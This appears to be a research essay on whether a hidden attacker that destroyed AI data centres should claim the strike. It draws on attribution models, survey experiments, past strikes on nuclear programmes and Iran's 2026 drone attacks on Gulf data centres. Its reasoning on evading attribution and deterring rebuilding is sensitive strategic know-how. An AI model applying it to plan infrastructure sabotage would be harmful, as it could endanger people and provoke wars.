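Better detection doesn't always help the defender. In one of the paper's examples, Iran has to guess between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is 75 percent sure. At first, evidence pointing to Israel makes Iran 76 percent sure, which is just enough. Israel attacks on 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on half. Iran then learns to detect Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. That makes Iran less sure that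 Israel is behind the attacks that look Israeli. In the end Iran punishes nobody, and both countries attack whenever they can.

In another example, American analysts learn of a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and become less willing to blame North Korea for an attack that doesn't contain it. The same reasoning should apply to claims of responsibility. A state's silence after an attack is some evidence that it is innocent if it usually claims its attacks, but not if it never does.

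Joseph and Malis (2025), in *Cover Stories*, point out that people infer who was responsible from the strategic situation as well as from wreckage. A government can counter this by pairing its covert action with an ineffective public policy, which gives people another explanation for the result. Their main example is the CIA's operation in Guatemala in 1954. A striker that burned the world's data centres would find this difficult, because no public policy could plausibly explain the fires. It would have to rely on other states having had the same motive.

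The model assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty, so it can't be used to predict when fear of the striker would prevent retaliation. It also allows the defender to punish two suspects for one attack if y is above one half. Baliga and colleagues admit that this may seem unlikely, and show how to rule it out, but it is more plausible after a loss on this scale. A government afraid of falling behind all its rivals might act on a 40 percent suspicion. The striker's silence would then spread the retaliation across several suspects instead of preventing it.

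### What people say they would do

Bloch and McManus tested the value of a denial in three survey experiments on samples of the American public. Everyone read a fictional news report of an attack that sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, along with evidence of who had done it. The attacking country then either claimed or denied responsibility, and participants rated four responses, from public condemnation to invasion. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

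| Attacker and evidence | Respondents | Effect of denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, identified by independent observers | 954 | Support for escalation almost 14 points lower |
| Qatar, identified by independent observers | 477 | About one and a half times as large |
| Iran, with satellite images, witnesses and intelligence | 492 | Less than a quarter as large, and not significant at the usual level |

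In the first experiment, the denial lowered average support for an air strike by 22 percent and for war by 19 percent. Bloch and McManus estimate that doubt about Iran's guilt accounted for 32 percent of the overall effect, less worry about America's reputation for 22 percent, and a weaker sense of insult for 10 percent. For Qatar, whose denial was probably easier to believe, doubt accounted for 60 percent. With the stronger evidence in the third experiment, the denial significantly lowered support only for condemnation and sanctions. Some people still doubted that Iran was guilty, and the denial still eased worries about reputation, but it no longer detectably changed how insulted people felt.

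Denial therefore seems to work mainly by leaving room for doubt, so it would probably help less when everyone already suspects the striker on good evidence. Bloch and McManus did not test silence or "no comment", but they expect both to restrain people less than a flat denial, because people may take them as admissions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, in which a Russian denial made no significant difference to support for force. The attacker's strength may explain some of the difference. Bloch and McManus chose attackers much weaker than the United States, and they expect a strong attacker's denial to matter less, because fewer people would want to escalate anyway. Few Americans may want to bomb Russian forces, whether or not Moscow admits to an attack. If so, the states most able to strike AI hardware would gain the least from denying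 a strike.

States can also distance themselves from an attack by using a proxy, such as an armed group they sponsor. They usually deny involvement too, because each method makes the other more believable, according to *At arm's distance*, a study of both. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* (Williamson 2024) reports experiments in three surveys of Americans about imaginary attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When a proxy carried out the attack, people blamed the foreign government modestly less and were less keen to sanction its leaders, but their attitudes to more forceful responses did not change.

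Military trainees reacted differently. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a scenario about an attack on American forces in Somalia. The casualties were four soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor, and the attack was either armed or cyber. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it crossed a threshold, for instance by answering a cyberattack with physical force or by retaliating against a sponsor for its proxy's attack.

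By that measure, 41 percent of the cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5 percent after an armed one. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an armed attack leaves fewer ways to escalate. But after a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent escalated, compared with the 43 percent expected from random choice. The harshest response, a physical attack on Iran, was more common when the Iranian army had attacked (27 percent) than when Iranian-sponsored insurgents had (7 percent). Yet 71 percent of the cadets who responded to the insurgents' attack thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

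The cadets were much less willing to use force against a sponsor that had kept its distance, while Williamson's respondents were no less willing, possibly because the cadets could hit the insurgents instead. Most cadets who wanted a military response preferred to do that. If a hidden attacker carried out the strike itself, there would be no one else to hit. Sukin and Hedgecock varied who attacked and how, but not whether anyone claimed the attack. They also argue that deniable attacks draw milder responses partly because states use them when less is at stake, and no country would consider the loss of its data centres a small matter.

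### Claim or stay silent

Suppose the victims answer a claimed strike with probability r₁. If the striker says nothing, they identify it with probability q, and then retaliate with probability r₀. The claim adds

r₁ − q·r₀

to the chance of retaliation. With r₁ = 0.6 and r₀ = 0.5, it adds 0.15 when q is 0.9 and 0.50 when q is 0.2. An obvious suspect gives up little by claiming the strike, while a well-hidden striker creates nearly all of its own risk.

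The striker also gains something if the claim makes the victims more likely to leave the hardware unbuilt. Let B be what their compliance is worth to the striker, C the cost of suffering retaliation, and Δ the increase in the chance of compliance that the claim brings about. The claim pays only if

Δ·B > (r₁ − q·r₀)·C.

The last three columns show how many percentage points the claim would have to add to the chance of compliance just to break even.

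| q | Added chance of retaliation | C is half of B | C equals B | C is three times B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 17.5 | 35 | Impossible |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 25 | 50 | Impossible |

Even obvious suspects shouldn't always claim a strike. If the victims are already 90 percent sure who attacked them, a claim tells them little, so it probably won't provoke much more retaliation or make them much more compliant. A well-hidden striker has more to gain from a claim and more to lose.

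The experiments give a rough check on the first row. Bloch and McManus compared a denied attack with a claimed one without telling people whether to believe the denial, so their result combines doubt with reluctance, as q·r₀ does. If average support for an air strike translated directly into the chance of one, which is a big assumption, a 22 percent drop from 0.6 would mean that a claim adds about 0.13. With the stronger evidence in their third experiment, a claim would add very little. No experiment described here covers the bottom row, where the victims have no likely culprit.

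The formula treats retaliation as equally severe whether or not the striker claims the attack, but the cadets' answers give us reason to doubt this. If victims hit a silent striker only half as hard, a claim raises the expected retaliation by 0.6C − 0.45·(C/2), or 0.375C, even when q is 0.9. That is two and a half times the increase in the table. Even an obvious suspect might then have good reason to keep quiet.

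The formula leaves out the risk that, if the striker stays silent, the victims may retaliate against somebody else. Say they identify the true striker with probability 0.2 and blame an innocent state with probability 0.4. If they act on either belief half the time, there is a 20 percent chance that they attack the wrong country. A striker that destroyed AI hardware to protect humanity would hardly want to start a war between the United States and China, though a ruthless one might not care or might even be pleased. If the striker thought such an attack two and a half times as bad as being hit itself, silence would be as bad for it as a claim, even before counting any extra compliance the claim would bring. It could also stay silent and claim the strike only if the victims were about to attack an innocent state, but they might not believe a confession timed to prevent the attack.

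### When the loss is too large to overlook

The attack on the Cole was small enough that two presidents tolerated it. Al-Qaeda did not claim the attacks of 11 September 2001 at first either, and Osama bin Laden denied responsibility within a week. The United States still began bombing Afghanistan less than four weeks after the attacks. The comparison is imperfect, because the evidence was better in 2001 and neither al-Qaeda nor its Taliban hosts could do much to America in return. Still, it suggests that a denial does little to calm a country that has suffered a disaster.

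Destroying data centres might kill few people, and the public might feel it more as an economic crisis than as an atrocity. Any government would have to acknowledge the attack, but it could pretend for a while not to know who was responsible by prolonging the investigation and asking for more evidence. If the suspect were weak, the government would have little reason to hold back, and politicians who wanted to look strong would have strong reason to retaliate. If the suspect could do terrible damage in return, the government might welcome an excuse to wait. An open claim would remove that excuse in the case where both sides most needed it.

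When retaliation could be nuclear, a much smaller increase in its likelihood can outweigh the benefit of a claim. Suppose the harm to the striker from a nuclear attack would be 100 times the value it places on compliance. A claim that raised the chance of such an attack by one percentage point would then bring no net gain, even if it turned certain defiance into certain compliance. No survey could measure a difference that small, and a striker's own estimate could easily be wrong by several points.

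Silence probably makes more difference to nuclear retaliation than to any other kind, because hitting the wrong country would do so much harm. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, if the benefit of retaliating is only a twentieth of the extra loss from hitting an innocent state, the defender has to be 95 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. A president who would fire cruise missiles on a strong suspicion would presumably want to be much surer before using nuclear weapons, and a believable claim could make them that sure.

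If the striker has nuclear weapons too, the victims may hold back for fear of a nuclear reply, even when they are certain who attacked. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that states become more cautious as a conflict grows more dangerous, because each further step does them more harm. That would lower both r₁ and r₀, and might make a claim by a nuclear power less risky than calculated above. But leaders may not stay cautious after such a loss. Pischedda and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the prospect of angry revenge makes nuclear threats believable even where carrying them out would be suicidal. Baliga and colleagues note that in 2018 the Trump administration said the United States might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A striker without nuclear weapons would have to take that possibility seriously before claiming to have destroyed America's data centres.

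## Did strikes on nuclear programmes stop them being rebuilt?

States have bombed each other's nuclear programmes several times, and a government can rebuild such a programme much as it could rebuild AI hardware. In the four cases below, the attackers wanted a weapons programme to stay stopped, though some said so more openly than others.

| Strike | Claimed? | Threat to strike again | Retaliation | Rebuilding | Other explanations |
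|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Yes, in public | None at the time | Not the reactor, but a larger secret programme followed | France refused to supply another reactor; the Gulf War ended the secret programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Not until 2018 | None in public | None | None known | Syria had relied on foreign help; civil war from 2011 |
| Operation Desert Fox, Iraq, 1998 | Yes | Yes, in public | Iraq fired on patrolling aircraft | Missiles, but no nuclear programme | Iraq had given up its nuclear programme in 1991 |
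| Iran, 2025 | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Limited in 2025 by the standard of the attacks in 2026 | Disputed | Further bombing and a blockade from 2026 |

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad before it had started up. The Israeli government had decided not to take responsibility, according to INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an essay by Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence. Prime Minister Menachem Begin claimed the strike anyway, apparently because an election was coming. Silence might have left real doubt about who did it, since Iraq was at war with Iran, whose aircraft had attacked the same site the year before.

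The Government of Israel declared that it would "under no circumstances" allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. This declaration, which became known as the Begin doctrine, is about the closest historical case to a state claiming a strike and making an explicit threat alongside it.

Israel faced few consequences for the claim. Washington condemned the raid and suspended a delivery of aircraft (Israel Foreign Ministry, 1981). Iraq did not retaliate. It had no border with Israel and no missiles that could reach it, and was already fighting Iran. Iraqi missiles hit Israel in 1991, but Yadlin thinks Saddam Hussein would have fired them anyway, to split the coalition he was fighting.

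Saddam plainly expected Israel to strike again, and *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, by the political scientist Dan Reiter, describes how he responded. He released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison, put him to work in September 1981 and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while weapons work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories, hide the heat they gave off and fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing. Fear of a second strike changed where and how Iraq worked, but it also gave Saddam a reason to want a bomb.

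Reiter says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave the same numbers on American television in 2003, and Reiter reports in a note that others dispute Hamza's reliability. Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar", and an American expert who had written an article with him decided he had begun to exaggerate. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* cites the journalist Bob Woodward's lower figure of 5,000 people. In both accounts the programme grew a great deal, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

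In *Revisiting Osirak*, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. She describes Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). A decade after the raid, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb, despite gross inefficiency.

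Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defence of the raid that Reiter knows of. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved too hard, and that this is why Saddam had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. The argument depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Tamsett assumes 25 kilograms a year, while the French estimated about 4, the Israelis about 8 and the CIA only 1. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Making enough for one weapon would also have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could have cut off the fuel. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes American documents that suggest the Europeans building the reactor had already contained the danger.

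By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter argues that Iraq would have had no weapon by 1991 with or without the raid, because it had not solved the engineering of the bomb itself. That seems right to me about 1991.

Israel's threat to strike again is hard to credit with any effect on Iraq. Iraq never replaced the reactor, but it wanted to, and Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. France refused to rebuild it. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret reactor of its own, which the Begin doctrine forbade, and dropped the project around 1988 because other parts of the weapons programme needed the resources.

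### Al Kibar and Desert Fox

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria had been secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike until March 2018. Unlike Iraq in 1981, Syria could have hit back, since it shared a border with Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons. Yadlin credits Israel's silence with giving Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, "room for denial", so he didn't have to respond. Seven months after the strike, American officials published their evidence about the reactor and the Israeli attack, and Assad still did nothing. Public doubt about who was responsible therefore can't fully explain his restraint, which may also have been easier because Israel never boasted.

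Israel was also less silent than it appeared. It told its main allies before the attack and other friendly governments afterwards. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported in 2009 that the Israeli prime minister had also asked his Turkish counterpart to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another reactor, but planned no further attack and would keep quiet if Assad did. If the report is accurate, Syria received a private claim of responsibility, along with a demand, a threat and an assurance.

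Syria is not known to have tried again, but that could be for reasons other than the threat of another strike. It had depended on foreign help, which became harder to get once the project was exposed. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the site. The threat could therefore have made the difference only in the three and a half years or so between the strike and the war.

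Operation Desert Fox came with the most precise threat of the four. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors. President Clinton announced the attack on television and said America must be ready to use force again if Saddam tried to rebuild his weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them.

After the invasion of 2003, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for those weapons. In 2004 it reported that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that it had found no concerted effort to restart it. The lack of a restart is consistent with Clinton's threat having worked, but the programme had stopped seven years before he made it. The group thought Saddam's first aim was to end sanctions, and that he meant to recover his weapons capability once they had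 gone. Iraq did go on building missiles despite Clinton's threat, and in 2003 United Nations inspectors ordered it to destroy a type that flew further than the rules allowed.

The bombing also deprived Washington of its best source of information, the inspectors, who left just before it began and stayed away for almost four years. The United States then invaded over weapons programmes that Iraq had mostly abandoned. Like Libya's fate, the invasion is a warning to any government weighing a demand to disarm.

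### Sixteen attacks, two of them in peacetime

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It finds that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when attacks are hardest to justify legally.

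This is the closest thing to statistical evidence on the question, but its peacetime finding is a careful reading of only two cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps say that Osirak and Al Kibar had been the only peacetime strikes since 1941. The finding also measures delay, and doesn't separate the effect of the bombs from the effect of a claim or a threat.

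They did identify one way an open attack might help. It can stigmatise a programme so that foreign suppliers back away, as France did after Osirak. They warned that this would do little against Iran, which needed less outside help and had the people to rebuild "in relatively short order". Iran had also spread out its facilities and might have had secret ones.

Braut-Hegghammer made a similar forecast in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief. She suggested that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A beginner may decide that starting again is too expensive. A state partway to making its own nuclear fuel might give up or continue. A state that has mastered the whole process, like Iran, may speed up, because it can replace what it lost and has powerful people with an interest in doing so. She doubted that repeated strikes would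 be a lasting solution, and thought a strike would need an offer alongside it.

### Iran: the threats and the second war

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Within hours, President Trump announced the American strikes and said they had "obliterated" the sites. Iran called this an exaggeration. Iran had already been firing missiles at Israel, and after giving warning, it retaliated against the United States by firing missiles at the American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed.

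In July 2025 Trump said more than once that the United States would bomb Iran again if it restarted its nuclear programme. On 29 December, with the Israeli prime minister beside him, he said he had heard that Iran was building up again. TRT World quotes him as saying that, if so, "We have to knock them down". He added that a deal would be "much smarter". According to Hindustan Times' *'We'll knock the hell out'*, he also conceded that nobody had confirmed the rebuilding, and he suggested that Iran might be using different sites from the ones he had bombed.

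On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Trump has given preventing an Iranian bomb as one of his reasons. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, but fighting resumed in early July, and Iran struck at several of its neighbours. (It had also attacked data centres in the Gulf.)

Trump then began to threaten Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that experts think lies 300 to 450 feet under solid rock. On 13 July he called it a possible target for "a nice big fat shot". On 21 July he said that American forces would hit the area "pretty soon, and very heavily", and that Iran could do nothing to stop them, as Naija News reported in *We Are Not Done With Iran*. More than three months later, in early November, he told a rally that America might have to "give them the hammer" and still listed Pickaxe among the targets left to deal with, Arab News reported.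 Trump said he was holding back to save lives, but an Iranian planner might attribute the restraint to the depth of the rock or the midterm elections.

Later in November, Trump suggested that large strikes could wait until the new year, according to *President Trump Just Got Handed a Warning from Israel* (tuzarapost, 2026), a newsletter that draws on Reuters and Axios. But Israel's military spokesman said that Israel was ready to attack without American help. On 1 December, *Israel on high alert over Iran, US wary of strikes* (Weiss, 2026) cited a report by Israel's Channel 14 that the Israeli government was pressing Washington for another campaign.

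### What Iran has rebuilt

Much of the argument about Iran mixes up what inspectors or satellite images have established, what intelligence services believe, and what politicians have said.

Inspectors know little about the current state of Iran's nuclear programme. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Iran has not let the agency back into any of the facilities bombed in June 2025. The agency doesn't know exactly where a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it holds any nuclear material. It also can't account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program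 remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs, with further processing. Interfax's *МАГАТЭ неизвестно расположение и состояние четвертого иранского объекта по обогащению урана* reports that the agency's satellite images show regular traffic at the tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but can't show what the vehicles are carrying.

Satellite images also show construction at some sites. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reports that in July CNN found repair work at Pickaxe and at Parchin, a military complex, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, published images of another underground complex, at Behjatabad, which Iran is building unusually fast. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex*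 (2026) says its purpose is unclear. It might house missiles, and nothing yet connects it to uranium.

The Wall Street Journal's *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges Into Pickaxe Mountain* reported in July 2026 on an Israeli intelligence assessment that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain the previous autumn. The institute's president called this plausible. The article also says that nobody is sure where the centrifuges came from, and that Iran may only have been storing the surviving ones somewhere safe, where they would not be enriching uranium. Israel was trying to persuade Trump to resume all-out attacks when the story appeared, which is a reason to treat the claim with care, though it may still be true.

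The leaders' own estimates are the least useful. Trump said in July that Iran would need 20 or 25 years to rebuild. By October, Western officials were saying that Iran had already rebuilt missile and drone factories, according to *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026), though the White House disputed this. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), thinks the strikes significantly delayed Iran but left it with the means to rebuild. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful.

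### Did the threats fail?

The fairest test of the threats is the eight months between the ceasefire of June 2025 and the war of February 2026. After that, damaged sites may have stayed damaged because the bombing continued or a naval blockade kept parts out, rather than because the threats deterred rebuilding.

On the simplest reading, the threats failed. If Israel is right about the centrifuges, Iran moved them after Trump had told it not to start again. Satellite images show that digging at Behjatabad began in December 2025. Work at Pickaxe went on steadily for 15 months up to July 2026, which means that it was under way before the first American bomb fell and carried on through every threat that followed. But Iran had commissioned Pickaxe years earlier, to replace a centrifuge workshop damaged in a 2020 explosion that may have been sabotage. None of this is proof that Iran was enriching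 uranium again. It looks more like what Iraq did after 1981, leaving the ruins alone where everybody could see them and putting whatever mattered underground. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has come close to saying so. He said in late November that Iran had built its underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). (He was defending the decision to keep inspectors out, so he had a reason to say it.)

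A second reading is that the threats never came with an offer that Iran could accept. Trump talked about a deal, but Israel had started the first war during nuclear talks, on the day inspectors were due to visit the new plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to them the day before. If Iran had been rebuilding by February, the second war was punishment for a violation. But Trump had said only two months earlier that the rebuilding was unconfirmed, and if Iran hadn't been rebuilding, the war showed that complying didn't protect it from attack.

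Iran also faced more than one attacker. An American promise of restraint would not have bound Israel, and according to Channel 14, Israeli officials hope that bombing Iran's energy industry would hasten the fall of its government. If Iran's leaders expected such attacks whether or not they complied, the harm they associated with complying (A in the earlier inequality) may have been too large for any threat to work. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in September that the case within Iran for building a bomb might be growing.

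By November the two sides were deadlocked over whether Iran could set conditions for inspections. Iran, China and Russia said in a joint statement that inspections could resume only after a full end to hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reports. The United States and three European governments replied that Iran's duty to admit inspectors was unconditional. Trump said he didn't need a deal to end the war. No talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had begun since February, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026).

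The third possibility is that the threats worked, and that without them Iran would have rebuilt faster. A year after the first strikes, CNN could find no repairs at the three main sites. Iran has the engineers, and it seems to have restored its missile factories within months, so perhaps it was afraid to touch the enrichment halls. But Trump had threatened the missile programme too, saying in December that he would support Israeli strikes if Iran continued with it. Iran rebuilt it anyway, presumably because it was at war and needed missiles at once. Enrichment halls are also harder to replace, and it makes little sense to repair a site that the enemy has already located and struck.

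A combination of the first two readings seems most likely. The threats probably kept Iran from openly restoring the known sites, but they don't seem to have stopped it preparing to continue somewhere deeper underground. The strikes also made violations harder for the striker to detect, because they ended inspectors' visits to Iran's nuclear facilities, which had taken place almost every day before June 2025.

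### What so few cases can show about claiming

Three strikes are too few to show whether claiming a strike affects rebuilding. Of the three programmes hit, the only one never rebuilt was the one whose attacker kept quiet. This count leaves out Desert Fox, because Iraq had no nuclear programme left to stop, and treats Iran as rebuilding, which favours the pattern. If claiming made no difference, the one unclaimed strike would still be the one success a third of the time. Even a perfect pattern would need six strikes, three claimed and three unclaimed, before the probability of it arising by chance fell to one in twenty.

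Attackers don't decide at random whether to claim a strike. Israel stayed silent about its strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor because Syria could retaliate. Osirak is the most informative case, because Begin seems to have claimed that strike for reasons unrelated to Iraq. It doesn't support the idea that an open claim and a stated threat are enough to prevent rebuilding. Al Kibar gives some support to the idea that silence prevents retaliation, since Syria was able to hit back and chose not to. In all four cases the victim knew, or could easily guess, who had attacked, so none involved a hidden striker.

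Some differences between a reactor and AI hardware favour the striker. A bomb is nearly as useful when kept secret, but a data centre would lose most of its customers. If AI companies had to work in secret, as Iraq's scientists did, a large part of the industry would not be worth rebuilding. That would satisfy a striker who wanted less AI hardware in the world, but not one who feared a hidden military project. Saddam also wanted a bomb partly to protect himself from the next raid, whereas a half-built data centre would not protect its owner from another strike.

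Other differences make the striker's task harder. Iraq needed France's help to rebuild, and France could refuse. The companies that design, make and buy most of the world's AI chips are based in the countries that would be rebuilding, or in allied countries. The Dutch firm that makes the most advanced lithography machines could in principle refuse to supply them, but it would be turning away its own country's allies to help whoever had just bombed them. Most countries with a few thousand imported chips resemble Braut-Hegghammer's beginners, and might well give up after one strike. The United States and China are at the other end of her scale. They would also be restoring an open, legal industry, whereas Iraq and Syria had a secret that embarrassed them. And because no inspectors would have counted their chips before the strike, the striker would have no baseline for judging how much had been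 rebuilt.

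## What happened when Iran openly attacked data centres?

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility, and Iran has repeatedly threatened more attacks since. The Gulf therefore offers the best evidence so far of how owners of computing hardware respond when someone openly attacks it and threatens to do so again.

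### What Iran said it had hit

Iran's responsibility was clear without a claim because it was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces. AWS was at first less explicit about the attack than Iran was. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS reported only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire, and did not confirm an Iranian attack.

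Iran gave a military reason for the attacks. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the Iranian news agency Fars said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. This is an odd reason for an attack, though it might make sense if Iran meant to watch which military systems failed. The US military does run some of its work on AWS. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites did any military work, and sees the attacks mostly as a message to everyone who supported American forces.

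The Bahrain part of the claim is also doubtful because RUSI attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. Iran may therefore have presented an accident as a deliberate hit.

Reports and claims of more attacks followed. Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report that a drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April. The next day Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. On 21 July the Guards said that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, in retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant that Iran was building. Neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed the attack when TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared the following day. Nobody could test the claim by checking whether Amazon's services were running, because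 its whole Bahrain operation had already been offline for months.

So even a known attacker with a track record can make claims that outsiders can't check. It can easily claim to have destroyed a site that was already out of use, so a government deciding how much to fear the attacker has reason to discount such a claim.

### What Iran demanded

The most specific threat came on 31 March. The Guards named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati AI firm G42, and said that after 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day, the companies should expect to lose a facility for every assassination in Iran. The Guards also told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to evacuate, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The next data centre reported hit belonged to Amazon, which was not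 on the list.

This threat met many of the conditions in coercion theory, including a clear demand, a deadline and a stated penalty for each violation. But Iran addressed it to companies, which could not comply. A chip designer can't call off an assassination, and although it can lobby Washington or leave the Gulf, neither would have met the demand by the following evening.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video about Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster of AI chips that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. It included a map that supposedly showed the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". In the target's bet, this was an attempt to raise the owners' estimate of d, the chance of detection. It can't have raised it much, since a building that will draw a gigawatt of power is hard to hide.

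Iran broadened its threats in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said it would destroy many of the region's undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities if the United States attacked again. Fakti's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure* also quotes him as saying, "We have not yet included these facilities in our list of targets." This is strange because Iran had spent months claiming attacks on Amazon, though he may have meant only the cables and the newer AI sites.

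On 30 November i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reported a further warning, in which Iran's top security official told CNN that Iran would target facilities still under construction for AI projects if the war resumed. This comes closest to the threat a striker would need to make against rebuilding, since it concerns hardware that doesn't exist yet. But the threat depends on whether the war resumes, not on whether construction continues. The Emiratis could safely finish every building if Washington held back, and abandoning the work might not protect them if it didn't.

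Iran was using the data centres as hostages, and its threat becomes more powerful as the Gulf states build more of them. An attacker who wanted AI hardware to stay gone would want the Gulf states to stop building them.

The threat to data centres may have done something to deter the United States. Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure*, which draws on the Guardian, said in late October that President Trump had backed out of new attacks seven times in four months. But Iran was also threatening the Gulf's oil facilities, and crude oil already cost more than $113 a barrel. Worry about oil alone could have given him enough reason to hesitate.

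### How long the services stayed down

At the start of March, AWS expected recovery to take at least a day, according to a notice that the networking company Alkira passed on to its customers in *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* records that the estimate had grown to several months by 30 April.

On 15 September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE. A zone is a group of one or more data centres, and AWS spreads some services across several zones so that they keep running if one fails. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report, says the damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone, which was more than those services could withstand. Some customers' data is lost for good. Most customers in Bahrain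 had already moved their work abroad, because AWS began telling them to do so after the first zone failed in March. AWS says the second failed in April, though Alkira had noticed trouble there on 23 March.

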